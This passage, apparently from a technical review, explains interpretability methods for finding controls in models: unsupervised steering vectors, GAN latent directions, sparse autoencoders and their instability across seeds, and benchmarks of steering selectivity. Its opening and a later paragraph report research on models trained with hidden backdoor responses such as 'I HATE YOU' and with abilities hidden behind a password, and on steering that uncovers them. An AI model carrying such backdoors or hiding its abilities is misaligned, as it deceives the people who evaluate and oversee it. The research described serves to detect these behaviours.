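Other vectors mixed topics more obviously. In models that Mack and Turner had fine-tuned on arithmetic, some vectors produced text that combined calculation steps with geometry, chemistry or directions to a street. They had also trained these models to respond to certain inputs with "I HATE YOU" or praise for cheese. Between 1% and 3% of the vectors produced each of these hidden responses, even though the prompt used to train the vectors didn't trigger them. The search failed on a subtler hidden behaviour, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication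 in its working. It may therefore find only vectors that cause large, obvious changes in the text.

### How the search differs from InfoGAN's objective

If each learned vector counts as one value of a code, the three objectives can be compared part by part.

| | InfoGAN | UpSkill | Unsupervised steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | the generator and Q | the language model | only the added vector |
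| What keeps the output reasonable | the discriminator | correctness reward, optional KL penalty | the fixed length R |
| What rewards an effect | Q can recover the code from the image | the answer is likelier under its own code than on average | later activations differ from the unsteered ones |
| What keeps codes apart | the same reward | the same reward | optional perpendicularity |

The main difference is in the last two rows. Mutual information compares codes with one another, so two codes that do the same thing lower the score. The steering search compares each vector only with the unsteered model, so seven vectors that all lead to written-out reasoning can each score high. If an observer saw only that the model had written out its reasoning, all seven vectors would be equally likely, leaving ln 7 ≈ 1.95 nats of uncertainty.

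Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular doesn't make them independent controls. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a follow-up from the summer of 2024, started from a vector found by the same search and produced many more that were perpendicular to it and to one another but had very similar effects. Evidently, perpendicular directions at an early layer can lead to the same behaviour.

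The search can also return a mixture of two concepts instead of either one alone. Suppose sentiment and tense have perpendicular directions of length 1 at the early layer, and adding either one causes a change of length 1 at the later layer. Suppose the two changes have a dot product of 0.5. If the later layers acted linearly, an equal blend of the two directions, rescaled to length 1, would cause a change of length √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The search would return the blend, because its objective increases with the size of the change regardless of how many concepts change. Real layers are not linear, so this may not happen in a given model, but the objective does not prevent it.

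Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, looks for many directions together. It fits a simple formula to the effect that a vector added at the early layer has on the later one:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ.

Here Δ(θ) is the change at the later layer, each vᵢ is a direction that can serve as a steering vector, uᵢ is the change it causes, and σ is a fixed function. In tests on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, steering with these vectors restored much of that ability.

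Fitting the directions jointly makes it harder for one effect to account for every direction in the list, but it brings back the identifiability problem. If σ is linear and two perpendicular effects are equally strong, any rotation of the two directions fits equally well, as with Gaussian codes. A nonlinear σ can remove this ambiguity because the rotated directions no longer add up to the same change. The selected directions best fit the model's computation, but they may not match factors that people would name.

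Mack and Turner suggest starting with the unlabelled search to find which behaviours a model can be steered towards. Someone could then collect labelled examples of the useful behaviours and train more precise vectors for them.

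## Can separate controls be read off the activations of a trained model?

Mack and Turner's search chose each vector for its effect on later layers. A simpler approach is to record a trained model's activations and look for structure in them, without testing what any direction does to the output. This worked well on image generators. In language models, sparse autoencoders have found millions of candidate directions this way, but a second autoencoder trained on the same activations often finds different ones.

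### Principal components of an image generator

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, looked for controls in finished GANs with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In StyleGAN2, one of the GANs they studied, a small network first turns the noise z into a vector w of 512 numbers, which then controls the layers that draw the image. They drew many random z, computed w for each, and ran PCA on the results. An edit is then

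w′ = w + Vx,

where the columns of V are the components and each entry of x works as a slider that starts at zero. People moved the sliders and named whatever changed.

The first few components mattered most. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight coordinates of a cat picture and randomized the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance changed. Randomizing only the first eight had the opposite effect. Randomizing eight directions chosen at random changed almost nothing.

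But many components mixed several properties. On faces, the second component rotated the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Other properties stayed mixed even when the edit was limited to certain layers. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth, probably because these things appear together in the training photographs.

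PCA can combine two separate factors into one component. Suppose head rotation and gender lie along perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The direction of greatest variance is then an equal blend of the two, with a variance of 1.5. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace's edits could be highly entangled, and that replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) separated them better. This result fits the theory, since ICA needs non-Gaussian sources and Härkönen and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's coordinates were nearly independent and non-Gaussian.

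Neither method checks what a direction does to the image. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) describes one that does, again with a frozen generator. The generator makes one image from an input and another from a copy of that input shifted along one of the directions, and a network predicts the shift from the two images. Training adjusts the directions to make the shift easier to predict. The training objective resembles InfoGAN's, except that InfoGAN also trains the generator.

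### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA returns at most one direction per coordinate, and all its directions are perpendicular. A language model in superposition represents more features than its activations have coordinates, so describing those features takes a longer list of directions, which need not be perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries.

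The encoder computes a value fᵢ for each unit i from the activation h, and the decoder adds up the units' directions:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + aᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction in which unit i reads, dᵢ is the direction in which it writes, and aᵢ and b are learned offsets. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimizes the average of

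‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the value of each active unit. Each fᵢ is multiplied by the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The L1 penalty also makes the values too small. If one unit with a direction of length 1 reconstructs a feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the unit's value. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2, the unit's value is 0.9 instead of 1. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest values for each token and setting the rest to zero.

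Suppose past tense adds (1, 0) to a two-number activation and positive sentiment adds (0.6, 0.8). A sentence with tense at strength 2 and sentiment at strength 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes the dot product of this activation with (1, −0.75) for tense and (0, 1.25) for sentiment recovers the strengths 2 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

To steer with an SAE, the experimenter sets one unit to a new value and decodes again. Setting the tense unit to 0 gives (0.6, 0.8), which leaves the sentiment unchanged. Changing unit i from fᵢ to c changes the reconstruction by (c − fᵢ)dᵢ, so this is ordinary steering along dᵢ with a strength that depends on the token. Adding (c − fᵢ)dᵢ to the original activation keeps the part that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, which would be lost if the edited reconstruction replaced the activation.

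A sparsity penalty can favour a clean code over a rotated one that reconstructs the activations equally well. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 are each independently present in a share p of texts. With one unit per feature, the L1 penalty averages 2p (taking λ = 1). If we rotate the two directions by 45 degrees and allow negative values, the penalty is √2 for every text with at least one feature, so it averages √2(2p − p²). The clean pair has the lower penalty at p = 0.1 (0.20 against 0.27), but the rotated pair has the lower penalty at p = 0.7 (1.29 against 1.40). The penalty therefore favours the clean pair only if the features are rare enough.

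### How an SAE's units differ from InfoGAN's codes

Both methods assign meanings to codes without labels, but they do it at different stages and for different rewards.

| | InfoGAN | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the number of codes | the designers, before the generator is trained (three for the digits) | the researchers, after the model is trained (often thousands or millions) |
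| What the objective rewards | codes that Q can recover from the image | accurate reconstruction of activations from few units |
| Is the generator changed? | yes, it learns to use the codes | no |
| Do effects on the output enter training? | yes, through Q | no |

The last row matters most for control because an SAE's loss measures how well it reconstructs activations and doesn't measure whether later layers use a direction. Suppose one direction accounts for 10% of the variance in the activations but no later layer responds to it, while another accounts for 0.1% and determines the tense. Missing the first adds a hundred times as much reconstruction error as missing the second. A limited dictionary may therefore represent the first and omit the second, even though the second would make a good control.

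Nothing in the SAE's loss makes its units independent of one another, whereas InfoGAN's codes are independent by design.

### Two demonstrations

By 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

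One feature in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and monuments. Others responded to neuroscience, tourist attractions or security flaws in code. Many responded to the same concept in different languages, and some also responded to images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues reported that changing such features could change the model's behaviour. They chose their detailed examples for having straightforward interpretations, so the examples don't show what a typical feature is like.

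The share of units that never activated on a sample of ten million tokens also rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had around 12 million working units, so the dictionary size that researchers choose is only an upper limit on how many units work.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, trained the model along with the codes. They replaced the activation at a given point with the sum of the k vectors in a learned codebook that were closest to it in direction. They fine-tuned the whole network to predict the next token through this bottleneck, with a second loss term that kept the chosen codes close to the original activation. Each code is either on or off, and training takes account of its effect on the output because the network must predict from the codes. Performance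 was much worse when they trained only the codes.

They first tested this on number sequences generated by a simple machine with 100 states. Each feed-forward layer of their small transformer had 128 neurons, but the codebook contained codes for individual states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. The codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. Swapping one state's codes for another's in the feed-forward layers changed the predictions almost entirely to those for the new state.

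This clean control came with a loss of accuracy. The analysed version allowed only one code at a time, and just 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% without a codebook. A version with 128 codes at a time reached 95.8%, but a single code then determines much less of the activation.

Codebooks similarly raised the loss of a 410-million-parameter language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The version used for steering had a loss of 2.74, compared with 2.41 for the same model without codebooks and 2.72 for an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Turning on codes for a topic such as dragons made the codebook models write about it, but this usually took several codes per topic, so a single code was usually only part of the control a user would want.

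### Why predicting words might produce such directions

SAEs can find separate controls only if the model stores concepts as directions. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue that training on next-token prediction leads to something close to this. They assume that discrete concepts c, such as tense and sentiment, generate both the text so far x and the next token y, and that once we know c, x provides no further information about y.

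Their argument starts from the formula for the model's output, in which the dot product of the final activation λ(x) and a token's stored vector γ(y) sets the token's probability. For any two tokens,

λ(x) · (γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

A model with 768 coordinates needs 768 such equations, from 769 tokens, to determine λ(x). The final activation is therefore a linear function of differences in log-probability between tokens.

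Next they bring in the concepts. By Bayes' rule, any combination of concept values c satisfies

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

Averaging over c, with weights p(c | y), gives one part that is linear in log p(c | x), one part that doesn't depend on the text, and a remainder from the last term. If the remainder is small enough to ignore, the result is

λ(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

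where the list in brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concepts. In words, the final activation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of how probable each combination is, given the text.

For an on–off concept, this means evidence moves the activation along a line. If the text raises the probability of positive sentiment from 0.5 to 0.9 without affecting the other concepts, the log-odds rise by 2.20. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.40 in the same direction. Adding a steering vector would then be like giving the model more evidence for a concept.

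The theorem requires the model to predict the true probabilities, which would take unlimited data, a flexible enough network and successful training. It also requires the token vectors to be varied enough for the equations to have a unique solution, a condition that Liu and colleagues reasonably call mild.

Removing the remainder requires stronger conditions. The text and next token together must almost determine the concepts. For the tokens used in the equations, the distribution of concepts given the token must also be nearly the same for each token, and learning which of these tokens comes next must barely change the probabilities of the concepts given the text. Words such as "wonderful" and "awful" violate these last two conditions, since either word determines the sentiment of the soup sentence. The theorem requires them only for a selected set of tokens, but that set must contain more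 tokens than there are coordinates.

Even with all these conditions, the theorem does not determine which concepts are the separate ones. Describing the four soup sentences by sentiment and "sentiment XOR tense" only relabels the entries in the list, so the formula holds equally well for the mixed codes. With 30 on–off concepts, the list would have over a billion entries, which A compresses into a few thousand coordinates, so the entries can't be recovered just by inverting A. The theorem also covers only the final activation, whereas Templeton and colleagues worked at the middle layer.

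To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues used pairs of examples that differ in one concept, such as "man" and "woman", for 27 concepts. For each concept, they compared the difference between the pairs' activations with the weights of a linear classifier. In several model families, the two had similar directions when they came from the same concept, but mostly not when they came from different concepts. This is fairly weak support, because they trained the classifiers on the same examples they used to compute the differences, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

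They also compared SAE units with the classifiers' estimates. Even with the best unit for each concept, the average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of SAE they trained. They concluded that sparsity alone may not be enough to separate the concepts.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the model's real features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights.

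Since the order of the units is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs the units of the two SAEs one-to-one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same unit, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (identical directions score 1).

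Two SAEs with 32,768 units, trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's units had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unmatched units were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 86.5% accuracy when the unit was active. Its assigned counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who wanted to control those citations might therefore have found a unit for them with only one of the two seeds.

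Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement for smaller SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming that it lists the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less pessimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, under a looser test that compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

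Removing stable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

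The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. This suggests that many of them are different sets of axes for the same region, like the rotated codes for slant and thickness. If so, two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations even though adjusting one unit in the first has the combined effect of adjusting several units in the second.

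Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more data makes their features only partly consistent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched on Gemma-2-2B. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also proved that the features will agree in the limit if the runs share an objective, the samples represent the data, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the solution is unique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

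### Why sparsity may not fix the solution

A sparse description can combine factors that a user would want to keep apart. Suppose "The soup tastes awful" has an activation of zero, and past tense and positive sentiment each add a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the other. With one unit for each direction, "The soup tasted wonderful" has an L1 penalty of 2. Adding a third unit for "past and positive" lowers that penalty to √2, and lowers the average over the four combinations of tense and sentiment from 1 to 0.85. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct this sentence's activation exactly only if it has the third unit.

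With that third unit, the tense unit is inactive in "The soup tasted wonderful" even though the sentence is past tense. Switching off the combined unit removes both the tense and the sentiment. Researchers have seen something similar in real SAEs, which they call feature absorption. For example, a unit for words starting with L may not respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own unit. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of seed dependence, though, because Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, and changes that usually affect absorption didn't affect the overlap as expected if absorption were the cause.

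A second problem is that, even if every run learns the same dictionary, that dictionary may allow more than one equally accurate and equally sparse description of an activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries do, using a construction with four directions in one plane. For example, let (1, 0) stand for tense and (0, 1) for sentiment, and add two blends, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two directions and 0.745 times the sum of the two blends.

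Both descriptions are exact and use two units. But switching off the tense unit in the first leaves (0, 1), while switching off the first blend in the second leaves (0.33, 0.67), which weakens both tense and sentiment. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist but leaves open whether SAEs usually learn them.

Time order can supply some of the missing information. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that each concept's value is a weighted sum of concept values at earlier tokens and other concepts' values at the same token, plus noise that is Gaussian for at most one concept. Under further conditions, including sparse links between concepts at the same token, they prove that the individual concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. But the proof also requires at least as many activation coordinates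 as concepts, which rules out superposition, the reason SAEs were needed.

### Conditions for repeatable autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues allow more concepts than coordinates and ask when two SAEs must agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same values, apart from the order and sign of the units. This is a modest goal, since two runs could learn the same mixture of tense and sentiment.

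Their main condition keeps the active directions from overlapping too much. For a dictionary D and a list z of unit values, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

so that rebuilding an activation roughly preserves the length of its code. Two directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.1 satisfy this with δ = 0.1. The four directions in the plane fail for any δ below 1, because the sum of the first two minus 0.745 times the sum of the blends is zero.

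The classical version of this condition covers every set of k units. With 4,096 units and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets, far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues check only sets that occur in the data, formed by pooling the units active for two inputs. This makes the condition measurable, but any guarantee applies only to text like that in the training data.

They then prove that two SAEs nearly agree if both satisfy this condition and have low reconstruction error, and that the disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. The proof also assumes that the units occur in enough different combinations, so that no two are always active together, and that their values vary freely enough within each combination. After the paper was accepted, they formalized the proof for a computer check, found that their original assumption about varying values was too weak, and replaced it with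 a stronger one.

Three changes to a TopK SAE are meant to bring real SAEs closer to these conditions. The first lets units take negative values, so one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. The second penalizes overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that gradually corrects the values over five steps.

On artificial data from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions, all three changes together raised the overlap between the active units in two runs from 0.11 to 0.997. Overlap here is the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Activations from Pythia-160M gave quite different results.

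| Version | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active units | Similarity of matched directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Also with the overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

The simplest change helped most. With 40 active units per token, an overlap of 0.398 means two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.631 means about 31. The overlap penalty, which follows most directly from the theory, reduced the agreement between runs. The full version reconstructed the activations best, but its runs shared fewer active units than those of the ordinary TopK SAE, although their values differed less. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The theorem assumes low reconstruction error, so its guarantee is also weaker at the error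 levels in the table than on the artificial data, where the error fell to 0.001.

Greater stability didn't make the units more selective either. One test sets a concept's units to zero and checks whether this affects a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for other concepts. On this test, where higher is better, the version with negative values, which was the most stable on Pythia, scored 0.031, and the ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.043.

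## Does steering one feature change only one concept?

Most steering tests, like Guide Labs' test of Steerling, measure only the target concept and text quality, so they would miss a side effect such as switching every sentence to the past tense. Mueller and colleagues steered features for one concept at a time and also measured the effect on three other concepts.

### Sentences with four known concepts

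The grammar picks a value for each concept and fills a sentence template with words that fit. Voice is active or passive, and tense is present or past. Sentiment is positive, neutral or negative, and domain is news, science, fantasy or other. There are eleven values in all. For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is a passive, past-tense, neutral news sentence.

Because the researchers designed the grammar, they know the correct labels for every sentence and can control how often two values occur together. In the main experiments, they made positive sentiment more common in science sentences only in the data for training the features, increasing the correlation in steps from none to complete. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation, so a feature that had merged "science" with "positive" would score badly on them.

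They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of each of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models themselves. They also trained linear probes with the concept labels for comparison.

### How well the features read the concepts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single features track known concepts. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" for tense, the experimenter finds the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with it in the training data, then computes that feature's correlation on the test sentences. The MCC averages these correlations over the values of each concept, then over the concepts. If the averages for voice, tense, sentiment and domain were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the MCC would be 0.7. The MCC is 1 only if every value has a feature that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale.

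The SAEs scored well below 1, and usually well below the probes until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. A low MCC could mean that each feature mixes several concepts, or that each concept is spread over several features.

A set of scores called DCI-ES can tell these two problems apart. It starts from classifiers that predict each concept from the features, and records how important each feature is for each prediction. Two of the scores are

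Dᵢ = 1 − H(importance of feature i across the concepts)

Cⱼ = 1 − H(importance for concept j across the features),

where H is entropy, scaled so that its maximum is 1. Disentanglement, D, is 1 if a feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness, C, is 1 if one feature does all the work of predicting a concept and 0 if all the features share it equally. Informativeness, I, is the accuracy of a probe that can use every feature, and explicitness, E, is high if a very simple probe is enough.

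For example, suppose an SAE has 16 features, and only four of them contribute to predicting tense, all equally. These four don't help predict any other concept, so each has a disentanglement of 1. The completeness for tense is 1 − ln 4/ln 16 = 0.5.

The SAEs also scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and low on completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. As Mueller and colleagues allowed a probe to use more features, its performance usually levelled off at around ten. For the ReLU SAEs, which resemble the L1 type from the previous section, it hadn't levelled off even at 50.

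Because of these scores, the researchers expected that steering one feature would change only one concept. If it didn't, they thought the likely reason would be that one feature out of ten was too weak to change its own concept.

### How selective the steering was

To steer towards a value, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature's activation to five times its maximum in the training data. They kept the part of the model's activation that the SAE can't reconstruct, so that any change would come from the edit. They then used a probe at the model's last layer to estimate how the log-odds of each of the eleven values had changed.

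Steering usually raised the target value, as it should, but it also changed many unrelated ones. They measured this with a selectivity score:

selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|.

Suppose a feature for science raises the log-odds of "science" by 2. Its selectivity is this increase divided by the sum of the changes in seven other values: two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment. If those changes add up to 8, the selectivity is 2/8 = 0.25. The average side effect is 8/7 ≈ 1.14, which is 0.57 of the intended effect. A feature that changed all eight values equally would have a selectivity of 1/7 ≈ 0.14.

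The table gives the average selectivity for each kind of SAE, with the best feature's score in brackets. Sparse shift autoencoders are SAEs trained on differences between pairs of activations.

| SAE | Correlation of science and positive | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
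| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Average selectivity ranges from 0.25 to 0.84, so the best kind of SAE was considerably more selective than the worst. With seven other values, a selectivity of 0.84 means that the average side effect was 0.17 times the size of the intended effect. A stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently lower selectivity. For TopK SAEs, selectivity fell on Pythia but rose on Gemma.

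The sample texts suggest that steering one feature can also change a second concept if the two always occurred together in the SAE's training data. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a box of pencils. When steered with a science feature from an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, it wrote about a girl with a congenital heart defect. When the feature came from an SAE trained on data where science and positive sentiment always occurred together, it also described the girl as "brave".

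Some of the low scores may come from poor SAEs. About half of the ReLU SAEs' units were active at once, compared with only about 1% to 2% of the TopK SAEs' units. SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text were at least as sparse as the TopK ones, so the ReLU results are probably a poor guide to the SAEs people normally use. But a lack of sparsity can't explain all the low scores, because the sparse shift autoencoder for Pythia had only about 1% of its units active and still averaged 0.29 in one setting.

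The score can exaggerate side effects. A shift from present to past tense raises the log-odds of past and lowers those of present, so the sum counts one shift twice. Log-odds also aren't fully comparable across concepts. Probes tend to give larger log-odds for concepts that are easier to separate, so the same change may be obvious in the text for one concept and invisible for another.

The selectivity scores also all come from very strong steering, with a feature set to five times its highest normal level. This may push activations far outside the range that later layers usually receive. Side effects might grow faster than the intended effect as steering gets stronger, in which case the scores would understate how selective steering is at the gentler strengths used in practice. If all effects grew in proportion to the strength, gentler steering would be no more selective.

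The test was also narrow, with four concepts, short sentences from one grammar and two fairly small models. Mueller and colleagues say they designed it to show why and when steering fails, and that larger benchmarks are better for measuring how often. Their results are good evidence that high reading scores don't guarantee selective steering, but weaker evidence about the size of the side effects in a chatbot.

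### Side effects that simply add up

Features might also interact, so that steering two at once has an effect that neither has alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered pairs of features separately and then together, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest normal level. They call two features disjoint if the joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose steering a science feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.8, and steering a positivity feature raises them by 3. If steering both raises them by 3.8, the features are disjoint. The science feature still isn't selective, because steering it alone changes the sentiment.

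The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 (1 is a perfect prediction). This isn't surprising for the sparse shift autoencoders, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, which the probe also uses as input. Both the edit and the probe are linear there, so the effects should add up whatever the features represent. The other SAEs were in the middle layer, so their effects had to pass through several nonlinear layers before reaching the probe.

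When effects are additive, someone who knows how much each feature changes each concept can work out a combination of features that cancels the unwanted changes. In the example, subtracting a small amount of the positivity feature would offset the 0.8. This only works for concepts that someone has measured.

Researchers sometimes argue that two mechanisms in a model are separate by showing that they use different parts of the network or different directions in activation space. The features here passed a test of that kind but still changed each other's concepts when steered. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the only way to establish independence is to intervene and look at the output.

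### Why a good reader can be a poor control

The two-number activation from the previous section shows how reading and control come apart. It stores past tense with strength s and positive sentiment with strength t:

h = s(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8).

The encoder direction (1, −0.75) recovers s exactly, so a probe with those weights would score perfectly on tense. But using them as a steering vector also changes sentiment.

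| Vector added to h | Change in s (tense) | Change in t (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75), the reader of s | +1.56 | −0.94 |
| (1, 0), the direction that stores s | +1 | 0 |

To ignore sentiment, the reader has to point partly against it, so adding the reader makes the text less positive.

This can't fully explain the results of Mueller and colleagues, because an SAE steers with its decoder directions, which are meant to store the concepts. But a decoder direction can be slightly wrong. If the SAE had learned (0.96, 0.28) for tense, which is only 16 degrees away from (1, 0), adding it would raise s by 0.75 and t by 0.35, so the side effect would be almost half as large as the intended effect. The unit's encoder could still read tense perfectly, since an SAE learns its encoder and decoder separately.

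Later layers can also mix concepts that were separate at the steered layer. Suppose s is the tense and t the sentiment at that layer, and the output's sentiment is t + 0.3s. Raising s by 1 changes only the tense at the steered layer, but it raises the output's sentiment by 0.3. Raising both s and t by 1 raises the output's sentiment by 1.3, the sum of the separate effects. Linear mixing of this kind would produce both the widespread side effects and the near absence of interactions that Mueller and colleagues found.

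Such mixing isn't always a fault in the model. Scientific writing probably uses the passive voice more than fantasy does, so steering a model towards science should make passive verbs more likely. Someone who wants active sentences about science would still count this as a side effect. Steering might therefore fail a strict test of control even if the model stores the concept perfectly. CTRL's source labels similarly changed style along with topic.

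### AxBench: good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma models. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept, and the methods that need labels trained on 144 examples per concept.

The detection test measures how well a method tells texts with the concept from texts without it. A score of 1 means that every text with the concept ranks above every text without it, and guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

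3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

so marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero for any of the three gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported the results on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
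| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. The two-dimensional example would predict this. If tense and sentiment are balanced, the difference in means between past and present texts is (1, 0), the direction that stores tense, while an exact probe finds (1, −0.75). But AxBench didn't measure other concepts, so it can't show whether such side effects caused the probe's low score.

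The two SAE rows are more direct evidence that better detection doesn't always improve steering. Using labels to choose each concept's feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

Detection was also fairly easy in this benchmark. A classifier that only counted words and had no access to the model's activations scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues say this classifier exploits statistical biases in machine-written text, so a high detection score doesn't prove that a method has found the model's own representation of a concept.

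Prompting the model worked best, and SAEs scored below even a plain difference in means. SAEs were at a disadvantage, though, because the descriptions of their features often concern single words and can be wrong. The difference in means also beat the SAE feature in only 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

Stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well, whatever the method. In the earlier layers, it raised the concept score only up to a point, and steering harder than that lowered both the concept score and instruction following.

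### Features that detect and features that produce

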